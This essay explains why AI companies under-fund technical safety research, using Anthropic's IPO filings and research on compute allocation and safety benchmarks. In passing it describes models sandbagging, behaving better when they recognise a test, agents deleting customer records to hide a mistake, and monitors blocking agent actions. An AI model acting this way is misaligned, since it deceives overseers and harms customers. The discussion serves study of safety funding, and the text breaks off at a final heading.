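# Why AI companies under-fund technical safety research, and how it competes for compute with training and serving models

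## What technical safety research is and what it uses compute for

Technical AI safety research aims to make AI models less likely to cause serious harm, or to find out whether they would. The harm can come from a person misusing a model, for instance to break into computer networks, or from the model itself acting against its developers' intentions. Much of this research happens at the companies that build the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, a guide to who uses the world's AI chips, covers five of them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Safety research at these companies uses the same limited stock of chips as building stronger models and running the services that customers pay for.

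Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in risk prevention is not enough, and that capability has to grow more slowly so that prevention can catch up. Slower growth would give safety researchers more time, but it would not by itself give them more compute.

### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips over time. A thousand chips running for a week provide a fixed amount of compute, which a company can use only once. Engineers measure compute in chip-hours or in floating point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly to include the software and data centres around the chips. The compute that developers use to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early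 2010s, according to figures cited by the economist Gan (2026) in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training is the computation that sets or later changes the weights. A training program gives the model examples, measures how far its output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats. In pre-training, which Bengio and colleagues describe as the most compute-intensive stage, the model learns patterns from huge amounts of data. Post-training then refines the model's abilities and behaviour.

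Inference means running a trained model without changing its weights. Answering a customer's question to a chatbot requires inference, as does running a safety test or using one model to check another's output for problems.

Capability research aims to make models able to do more. It includes the many experiments that look for better methods as well as the final training runs. According to Gan, a company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and the compute that goes to safety neither serves customers nor advances the frontier. The opportunity cost of safety research, which is the value of the best alternative use of that compute, can be high even when the company has already paid for the chips.

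### The main kinds of safety work

**Alignment training.** A model is aligned to the extent that it uses its abilities in line with human intentions. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, its researchers develop methods, training environments and datasets to make its model Claude helpful, harmless and honest. The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model writes several answers to the same request and people rate them. Usually a second model learns to predict the ratings, so that people don't have to read every answer. The training program then adjusts the first model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The chips do inference while the model writes answers and training while the weights change.

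Researchers in this area run that loop many times, varying something each time, then check how the resulting models behave in situations that weren't in training. They check this because a model can learn a goal that fits all its training examples but leads to the wrong behavior in new situations. Such an experiment takes little compute on a small model. It takes more as the model size and the number of variants grow, and a lot when researchers want to know whether a method still works on a frontier-size model. Testing an idea about pre-training properly takes even more, because it means repeating the stage that uses the most compute.

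**Interpretability** researchers try to understand what happens inside a model, work that Anthropic's *Research* page calls a foundation for AI safety. They run a model on a large collection of texts, record the numbers that pass between its layers, and look for patterns that correspond to recognisable ideas or plans, often by training a separate, smaller program to find them. They may then alter one of the internal numbers and run the model again to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Studying one behaviour takes little more than repeated inference, but trying to map a whole frontier model takes far more compute, because the recordings are enormous and the pattern-finding program has to train on them.

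**Dangerous-capability and behaviour tests** measure what a model could do if it tried and what it tends to do when nobody has told it how to behave. Testers give the model problems in areas such as hacking or biology, or put it in a staged situation where it could gain by cheating, and count the results over many attempts. Nearly all the compute goes to inference. One attempt uses little, though a long task with tools uses far more than a quiz question, and the company has to run the whole set again for each new model.

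Two things increase the compute needed to test a model. Models often do better with more compute at inference, so a tester looking for the upper limit of a model's ability has to give it as much as a determined attacker would. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To catch this, *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project's set of proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, suggests training the model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears. The test then needs compute for training as well as inference. Other tests use very little compute. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help, and the main expense is likely to be the people.

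A monitor inspects a model's activity while the model is in use. It may be a small classifier that labels text as harmless or suspicious, or another full-sized model that reviews the first one's activity. Monitoring uses compute for as long as the monitored model runs, and it uses more as traffic grows.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents shows how many checks safety work can involve. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, published by Reuters, reports that about 30,000 agents, models that carry out tasks of many steps with software tools, were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The company screened every action before the agent carried it out, making more than a billion decisions that month, or over 370 a second. The monitors blocked about one action in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 per billion.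 A separate monitor reviews the records afterwards and flags one or two in every thousand for closer study, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Neither article states how much compute the monitoring used. The counts are Anthropic's own, from its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, though the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such numbers from within.

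Companies seldom publish how much compute a single safety project uses, so any ranking of these kinds of work by compute has to be inferred from what the work involves. Infobae relays a remark from Anthropic that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large frontier models. A company that gives safety a small share of its compute has an interest in saying so, but the remark is plausible because many safety projects study a model that already exists. Amodei, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Studying them takes inference and some modest training runs. The AI Futures Project adds that some safety agendas need large amounts of compute, either ahead of time for the science or at runtime for things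 like better monitoring. Both claims can be true if most projects are small and a few are very large.

### Research and safeguards

Compute used ahead of time affects budgets differently from compute used at runtime. A company pays once for the knowledge that research produces. Gan models this knowledge as a stock, so a method learned this year continues to protect the stronger models of later years. Safeguards are protective measures in a working system, and safeguards such as monitors use compute each time the model runs.

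Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research project takes 1,000 chip-hours and produces a filter that adds a hundredth of a second of chip time to every action it checks. After 360 million checks, the filter has used as much compute as the research. At a billion checks a month, that takes about eleven days. From then on, the filter accounts for most of the compute, and the company cares about the monitoring overhead, which is the compute the filter adds to each unit of ordinary use.

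One-off and recurring uses of compute are harder to separate than the example suggests. Safety training that changes a model's weights need not add compute to each answer, but the company has to repeat it for every new model. An interpretability tool starts as research but uses compute continuously once someone builds it into a live monitor. Findings about today's models may also not hold for their successors, a possibility that some versions of Gan's model include. Developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards so that a single failure does less damage, as the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes. A company that runs all these layers uses compute in both ways, and the share it devotes to safety depends on which uses it counts.

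### Where safety research ends and capability research begins

The share also depends on how the company labels work that makes a model both safer and a better product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. People who rate a model's answers mark it down for explaining how to make a weapon, but also for misreading the request or giving a muddled reply. One training run uses all those ratings, so the company can't tell from the computation how much of the chip time was for safety.

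The definitions of safety and capability research do not help much in telling them apart, because both depend on what the work is meant to do. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that cloud providers can tell whether a job on their machines is training or inference, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two. It thinks a regulator would struggle to separate them, partly because the company knows more about its own projects than any outsider and partly because the distinction itself is unclear. Even work done purely for safety can produce a method that makes models more capable, which is called a capability spillover.

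Any published figure therefore depends on how the company counts work that advances both safety and capability. Soni reported that about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI research compute went to safety in one week of July 2026. Anthropic counted compute that advanced both equally as capability. The company calls the figure conservative, and this rule does make it lower. If another 6 percent of the compute had been evenly mixed, counting it as safety would have doubled the safety share.

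### Two meanings of "under-funded"

People who call safety research under-funded may mean that a company spends little on it compared with capability research. In the standard case of the model of frontier compute, Gan assumes that a company puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers, so capability research gets ten times as much as safety research. An auditor could check whether a real company divides its compute this way, given access to its accounts and an agreed rule for counting work that is both safety and capability research.

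Or they may be comparing the budget with what society would choose if it counted all the harms, including those to people with no say in the company's decisions. By that standard, safety research is under-funded if giving it one more unit of compute would prevent harm that outweighs the value of that unit's current use. Judging this requires estimating how much harm is at stake and how much of it the extra compute would prevent, which can't be read from the company's accounts.

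A low share of compute does not prove that safety research is under-funded. Two companies might each give safety 5 percent of their compute. At one, the safety team is short of good ideas and of people to try them, so more chips would mostly go to repeating old experiments, and 5 percent may be plenty. At the other, researchers wait weeks for chips to run tests that would expose serious flaws, so 5 percent is too little, and 20 percent might be too. Capability research may also get more chips simply because training a frontier model takes more of them than studying one.

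The forum post *How much of AI labs research is safety* states a belief that the safety share of company research should be very high, but sets that belief aside to measure the actual share. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and other researchers for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That call is a judgement about what society needs, so a measured share of 6 percent would neither confirm nor refute it. The figures also cover different things, since the third refers to budgets and the 6 percent to compute.

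Gan points out that nobody has measured how productive safety research is, meaning how much danger a given amount of it removes. Amodei thinks a month of safety work yields much more now than it did a few years ago, because researchers have current models to work with. Gan finds this encouraging but doesn't think it gives regulators a number they could use. Even a firm measurement could support giving safety research either more compute or less. If the research is very productive, each extra unit of compute prevents more harm, but a company also needs fewer units to reach a given level of safety.

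## How a lab divides one pool of compute

A company that wants to give its safety researchers more chips this month has to take them from capacity it already holds, most of which it chose a year or more ago, or buy more at short notice. Anthropic's accounts show this in practice. The company applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, so it had to publish a prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The prospectus and its later amendments cover what the company spends on compute, what it has promised to spend, and what it earns.

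### Buying capacity years ahead

Anthropic buys compute capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, under contracts that run much longer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It must pay Google at least $114.5 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, regardless of how much capacity it uses. Its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, is more flexible because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027.

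According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), these commitments came to $900.9 billion by November 10, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace, which is slightly less than the payments due. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it can cover a gap for a while. But it is counting on revenue growth to pay for these contracts, and compute used for safety research mostly doesn't bring in revenue.

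The company signs these contracts before it knows how much compute its customers will use, as The Indian Express points out. If it buys too much, it pays for idle chips. If it buys too little, it has to turn customers away, take chips from research, or buy short-term capacity at a higher price.

Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That was nearly as much as the $5.56 billion it spent on all compute in the second quarter. It went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on short-term compute, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The quarter also included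 $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, which is more than the whole loss. A lab can therefore enlarge its pool of compute within a few months if it is willing to pay extra. Anthropic hopes to stop paying extra by replacing short-term compute with its own dedicated infrastructure as that comes online.

### From the contract to the job

Once the chips are running, Anthropic treats them as "a single, fungible pool" (a phrase Gan quotes from the prospectus), meaning that any part can stand in for any other. The company divides the pool among research, model development, customers and its own internal use. The chips include Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic wrote its own software to spread work across them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

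A lab can switch a chip between inference and training within a day. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, described how Anthropic did this at Project Rainier, a group of Amazon data centres with about a million chips running Claude. Most of the chips did inference, but in the evening Anthropic used some of them for training runs, which it paused during the day when customers came back.

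Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. It plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", as Gan quotes the prospectus. Managers presumably settle the large trade-offs, since they run the company from day to day. A board oversees them, and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of its members. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its stated purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects alongside its stockholders' financial interests. Its directors can therefore give safety research compute that would have earned more elsewhere, but the duty doesn't specify how much.

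Anthropic also doesn't publish a schedule for revising compute budgets, but its contracts and practices suggest that the split can change on very different timescales. Long-term contracts fix most of the total a year or more ahead. Short-term purchases and 90-day cancellation clauses allow changes within a quarter, and the day-and-night routine at Project Rainier moved chips within hours. A safety team could get a few thousand chips for a week from the daily schedule, but if it needed a tenth of the company's compute for two years, managers would have to plan for that when they sign contracts.

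The jobs competing for the pool differ in how long they can wait. A customer wants a reply in seconds and may go to a competitor if it takes longer. A final training run, which produces the model a company releases, occupies a large block of connected chips for a long time, and interrupting it delays a product. Experiments are smaller and can usually wait.

The company's own agents also use compute. Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Generating that code takes inference on chips that could otherwise serve customers.

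There is no technical reason to give safety research priority over other research when assigning chips. It is probably among the easier kinds of work to postpone, because no customer notices when an interpretability experiment runs a week late. The exception is tests that a company has to finish before releasing a model.

### How spending divides between research and customers

Gan calculates that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense and $16.286 billion of revenue for that period. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, or 27 percent of the compute expense.

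The 73 percent includes the cost of serving people who use Claude for free, which Tom's Hardware estimates was at most $640 million. Subtracting that leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent of the total, for training, research and internal use. That sum includes safety research, but also agents that write ordinary business software. These percentages are shares of spending, and a dollar buys more chip-hours under some contracts than under others. If paying customers' requests mostly run on the cheaper capacity, they use more than 27 percent of the chip-hours.

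Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending includes two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on press reports, which gave 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion, a gross margin of 40 percent and model training costs of $4.1 billion. The other 60 percent of revenue, or $2.7 billion, was presumably the cost of inference. Training and inference together come to $6.8 billion of compute for the year. That is fairly close to the $7.3 billion that Anthropic's prospectus later showed, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted on the blog thezvi.

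| Company and period | Compute spending | Spent on serving | Share spent on other uses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | $1.02 billion | 56% | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 (estimate) | $6.8 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $2.38 billion | 73% | Tom's Hardware |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $180 million | $38 million | 79% | Epoch AI |
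| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $192 million | $9 million | 95% | Epoch AI |

MiniMax and Z.ai had sales of only $53 million and $27 million in these periods, so it isn't surprising that research took most of their compute. Anthropic's case is odd because its revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, yet the share of its compute spending that went to serving paying customers fell from 44 to 27 percent. Its spending on serving them rose only about 2.3 times. Cheaper inference explains some of this, but Anthropic also states that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had available, and Tom's Hardware infers that the shortage held serving costs down. Anthropic also missed some sales to customers who would have paid for more capacity.

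At OpenAI, by contrast, research and development fell from about three quarters of compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates reported by Gan. I don't expect any one company's split to stay the same for long.

 

The total is also growing fast. Anthropic spent $1.39 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2025 and $5.56 billion a year later, doubling every six months. Gan warns that Anthropic was among the fastest-growing labs over that year and that spending is not the same as physical compute. At that rate, a safety team needs twice as much compute every six months to keep its share of the pool, and its share halves if its number of chips stays the same. Anthropic's revenue has grown even faster than its compute spending, from $0.40 per dollar spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

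### Final training runs and experiments

Most research compute goes to work that the public never sees. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

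To get these figures, Denain and Wu compared each company's research compute bill with the estimated cost of the models it released, allowing three months between spending and release. They estimated the cost of a training run by dividing the number of arithmetic operations it took by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly price of a chip. For example, a run might take 10^25 operations on chips that have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second but average a quarter of that. Each chip then performs about 8.9 × 10^17 operations an hour, so the run takes about 11 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $22 million.

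Several of these inputs are rough. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Final runs also keep chips busier than experiments do, because experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting. So final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. But even if the OpenAI figure were doubled, about four fifths of the research compute would be left for work other than final runs.

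Cancelling a famous training run would free less compute for safety research than people might expect, at least on OpenAI's 2024 proportions, when final runs cost about $500 million out of $5 billion. Most of the compute goes to experiments, which a company can trim a little at a time. But the company also uses experiments to decide what to put in its next final run, so trimming them could hurt later models.

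### What moving one percent would cost

Suppose Anthropic had moved 1 percent of its compute from paying customers to safety research in the first half of 2026. One percent of $8.945 billion is about $89 million. Paying customers used at most $2.38 billion of compute and brought in $16.286 billion, or about $6.84 for each dollar of compute. If the compute it moved would have earned the average amount, Anthropic would have given up

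$89.45 million × 6.84 ≈ $612 million

in revenue. One percent of the whole pool is 3.8 percent of what customers used, so the calculation takes away 3.8 percent of the revenue. Since the chips would still be running, Anthropic would save nothing on compute.

The $612 million is an average, but the opportunity cost depends on the revenue from the particular chip-hours that the company takes away. A company rationing compute would start with the customers who pay least for each chip-hour. It might not need to reduce paying customers' use at all. Free users accounted for up to $640 million of compute, and cutting their use by 14 percent would release the same $89 million with no immediate loss of revenue, though some free users would have become paying ones.

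Anthropic could also reduce use by raising prices. Gan cites estimates by Demirer and colleagues that a 1 percent price increase reduces purchases of language-model output by slightly more than 1 percent in the short run. If the reduction were 1.1 percent, Anthropic would need to raise prices by about 3.5 percent to reduce use by 3.8 percent. The higher price would make up for most of the lost sales, so revenue would fall by less than $60 million, a tenth of the first estimate. But one company's customers can switch to another's models, so they probably respond more strongly to price than buyers in the market as a whole. Anthropic has been cutting prices instead. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, almost exactly what the 1 percent transfer would cost at the average rate.

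Anthropic could also limit the loss by buying short-term capacity. If that cost twice as much as contracted capacity, which is an invented figure, Anthropic could replace the $89 million of compute for about $179 million and keep every customer. This only works when someone has suitable chips to sell, and the company's statement that demand consistently exceeds its supply suggests that it can't always buy as much as it wants.

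Lost revenue also overstates lost profit. Anthropic spent about 19 percent of its revenue in the half-year on partner fees and marketing. The partner fees would fall along with sales, which could reduce the loss by up to about $116 million.

Customer growth and usage-based pricing make the loss larger. The Indian Express reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900 percent, which means that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900. When a customer leaves because the service is slow, the lab also loses that future growth. About 80 percent of revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, so a cut in capacity reduces income immediately. The $612 million estimate is probably too high for a small, well-chosen cut over six months, but it could be too low for one that drives growing customers to a competitor.

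This calculation assumes that customers were waiting for the chips. At night, when demand is lower, a chip-hour may earn nothing from serving. If half of the transferred compute came from hours that would have earned nothing, the loss at the average rate would drop to about $306 million. Many safety experiments can run at night and pause in the morning, as Anthropic's training runs did at Project Rainier. Monitors can't do this, because they need the most compute when customer demand is highest.

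Some chips may be unsuitable for serving customers at any time of day. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that doesn't fit them. Gan suggests compute built for training as a possible example. The company also expects that it may receive new hardware before it has the revenue to support it. With $70.7 billion of payments due in a year, a modest error in forecasting demand could leave a lot of capacity without customers. Giving those chips to safety research would not reduce sales.

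Safety research could use chips that only suit training without displacing other work only if nobody else at the company wanted them, and capability researchers usually would. Using them for safety therefore slows model development rather than reducing the quarter's revenue, and the company's accounts don't record the delay. Gan roughly estimates how much a lab values research compute from how the lab behaves. Anthropic calls itself first and foremost a research lab and keeps compute in research while customers ask for more, so it seems to value a unit of research compute above the revenue it would earn by selling that unit. That comparison applies to the last unit sold, which may bring in far less than the average $6.84 per dollar. It also assumes that Anthropic could use the same chips to serve customers, which isn't true of hardware that only suits training.

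## Why benchmark scores and revenue reward capability work

A lab that uses chips for research while customers are waiting for them expects the research to bring a return later. Managers can see signs of that return within days of a capability experiment, but most safety research produces no comparable signs, even when it succeeds.

### From an experiment to revenue

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of real bugs from open-source software, and a model's score is the share it fixes. Suppose a team thinks a new mix of training data would help with such bugs. It trains two small models that differ only in their data and compares their scores. If the new mix does better, the team tries it on a larger model, because some gains disappear at scale. If the gain holds up, the company uses the mix in its next release.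 It publishes the scores at launch, developers try the model, and those who like it change a line in their software to send it their requests. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, so extra requests bring in money straight away.

Any of these steps can fail, and benchmarks also lose their usefulness over time. OpenAI no longer reports SWE-bench Verified scores, according to PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026). But a manager deciding how to allocate chips next month has a number for every step.

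Anthropic describes the last steps itself in a draft of its IPO prospectus, which Reuters reviewed in September (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). In it, Anthropic stated that new models drive customers' usage and therefore revenue, and that a lab can't stay at the frontier without a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. If releases overlap, there is presumably no quiet period after a launch when chips become free for other research. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier.

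According to the public filing, as quoted in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*, model versions released in the six months to the end of September 2026 brought in over 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. That is at least $13.4 billion of the $16.8 billion total. Anthropic would not necessarily have lost all of that without the new models, because many customers move to the latest version when it appears and would have kept paying for the old one, at least for a while.

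How long they would have stayed depends on the alternatives. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long, and freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The Chinese company Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A model that sells at a premium may therefore face a cheaper equivalent within months.

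Anthropic's third quarter gives some idea of how much a run of weak models can slow a company's revenue growth. Its quarterly growth fell from 145 percent to 45 percent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes much of this to models that compared badly with rivals', saying that users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Price cuts explain little of the fall. They reduced growth by about $600 million, on second-quarter revenue of roughly $11.6 billion, so growth would have been about 50 percent without them. Other explanations are harder to rule out, including a seasonal dip, the shortage of compute, and the impossibility of sustaining 145 percent quarterly growth.

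PitchBook thinks benchmark leads matter less than this suggests. It gives them a "six- to 12-month half-life" but expects the cost of switching to last, because customers have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into their software pipelines and compliance procedures. That should help the company through a bad quarter, but it is less reassuring about a bad year, because five customers supplied roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and many customers can cut their spending at any time (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*).

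Because models go out of date so quickly, OnlyCFO asks how much research a lab has to keep doing just to hold on to its current revenue. If 50 percent of Anthropic's research and development spending counted as a cost of sales, its gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs) would have been about 55.5 percent in the first half of 2026. The 50 percent figure is arbitrary, but a manager who thinks this way will see capability compute as close to a routine cost of keeping existing revenue, and will be reluctant to let safety researchers use it.

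Anthropic also expects capability gains to compound, and told investors that each version of Claude helps build the next. Its staff use Claude to run experiments, process training data and write code. The value of this use at customer prices grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. If the gains do compound, taking chips from capability research this quarter delays later models as well as the next one.

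### Where the chain breaks for safety

Suppose a safety team finds a training method that makes an AI agent less likely to do something destructive, such as deleting a customer's records to hide a mistake. To use invented numbers, the old model does this once in 10,000 tasks and the new one once in 100,000. A customer who runs 1,000 tasks a year has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no such incident with the old model and a 99 percent chance with the new one. Nearly all customers have the same experience with both, so they have no reason to pay more for the safer one. If a capability team raised the success rate on ordinary tasks from 60 to 66 percent, the same customer would get 60 more completed tasks a year.

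The company can't easily see the improvement either. To be 95 percent confident that the incident rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 tasks in a row without an incident. For one in 100,000, it takes about 300,000 tasks, which requires a lot of inference. If a year passes without an accident, managers can't tell whether the safety team prevented one or whether none would have happened anyway.

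More testing doesn't fully solve this, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Wang and Soni quote Anthropic's warning that models' potential awareness of evaluations is a "significant limitation" on the company's ability to assess their safety. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company's warning that some abilities may come to light only after release, and that it may then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense". Avoiding that expense is a commercial reason to test before release, but it only justifies spending as much on testing as the company expects to save.

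In the draft prospectus, Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive", said their returns are unclear, and noted that it has to divide limited funds among compute, expensive staff and safety. It also said it believes the market will reward reliable, trustworthy and secure AI. These views are compatible, because a company may expect safety in general to be rewarded without knowing which projects will earn the reward. That general expectation is little help to a manager comparing an interpretability proposal with a coding experiment that has already raised a benchmark score.

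A company's safety work may not protect it from the effects of another lab's failure. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that a serious incident at any frontier lab could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, hurting Anthropic's business even if its own models did no harm. The benefit Anthropic gets from using compute for safety therefore depends partly on how its competitors use theirs.

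A safety-minded company can also favour capability work for safety reasons. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* describes the argument in Anthropic's prospectus as a paradox, because the company holds that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, although more powerful AI is more likely to act in unexpected or dangerous ways. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, includes in a list of criticisms a comment from the company that "you can’t do safety from second place", which rests on similar reasoning. The argument has some merit, since researchers can't study the most capable models without access to them. But it has no obvious limit, because it would justify moving compute from safety to capability whenever a rival came close.

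### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A safety team could try to show its progress through benchmark scores of its own. Many safety benchmarks exist, including ones for truthfulness, ethical judgement and resistance to misuse. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) examines whether these scores measure anything that capability research wouldn't improve anyway.

They began with the results of dozens of models on standard capability benchmarks, covering things like general knowledge and reasoning. They put the results on a common scale by counting how many standard deviations each model was above or below the average. Then they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models. A model's capability score is

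capability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ

where each z is its standardised result on one benchmark and each w is the weight the method gives that benchmark. This one number captured about three quarters of the variation, which means that a model that is good at one of these tests is usually good at the rest.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means both put the models in the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. The correlation was around 0.8 for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and for ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement. Many safety benchmarks also correlated highly with the compute used to train the models. Tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, correlated much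 more weakly with capability. On a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models did worse because they contained more information that could help someone build a weapon.

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety. It can happen without dishonesty, because a safety team that needs rising scores to defend its budget will do better with a benchmark that every new model improves on than with one where scores stay flat.

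A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate with capability. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users, whatever caused the improvement. Capability may also not be the cause of higher safety scores, since companies that spend more on training may also spend more on safety. And a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because a test that produced random numbers would have one too. The study's stronger lesson is that using safety compute to raise a score adds little if scaling up the model will raise it anyway.

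Several of the same researchers followed this up in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025). Tests like TruthfulQA mix up whether a model knows the truth with whether it states what it believes. MASK separates the two by asking a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then giving it a reason to lie. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but weren't more honest about them. So a good safety benchmark can measure a problem that capability research doesn't fix. But the result was unflattering to the best models on the market, and a company has little reason to put a score like that in a launch announcement.

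Test awareness is another problem, which the 2024 correlations couldn't detect. If more capable models are better at noticing when they are being tested, they can get higher safety scores without behaving any more safely in real use.

### Human feedback as safety work that sold

Some safety work has been very profitable. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, partly to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down as rules. Five years later, the technique made language models much easier to sell.

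GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, had learned to continue text, so someone who asked it to explain the moon landing to a child might get back a list of similar requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The team then trained the model further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, using the contractors' rankings of its answers.

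The team then compared the models on prompts from OpenAI's customers. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, which also had 175 billion weights, about 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many, to the full GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3. Human feedback was therefore a much better use of chips than a bigger model for making a product that customers liked.

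OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its customers and trained ChatGPT with similar methods later the same year. Safety work can therefore improve performance, at least if performance means doing what the user wants.

But the safety gains were uneven. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where it was supposed to rely on a given text, and it produced fewer toxic answers when the prompt asked it to be respectful. When a prompt asked for toxic text, it was more toxic than GPT-3 because it followed instructions better. It showed no significant improvement on tests of bias. During training, the contractors had put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request could cause harm. One training process made the model both easier to sell and, in some ways, safer for other people, but these were separate improvements.

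### What buyers pay for now

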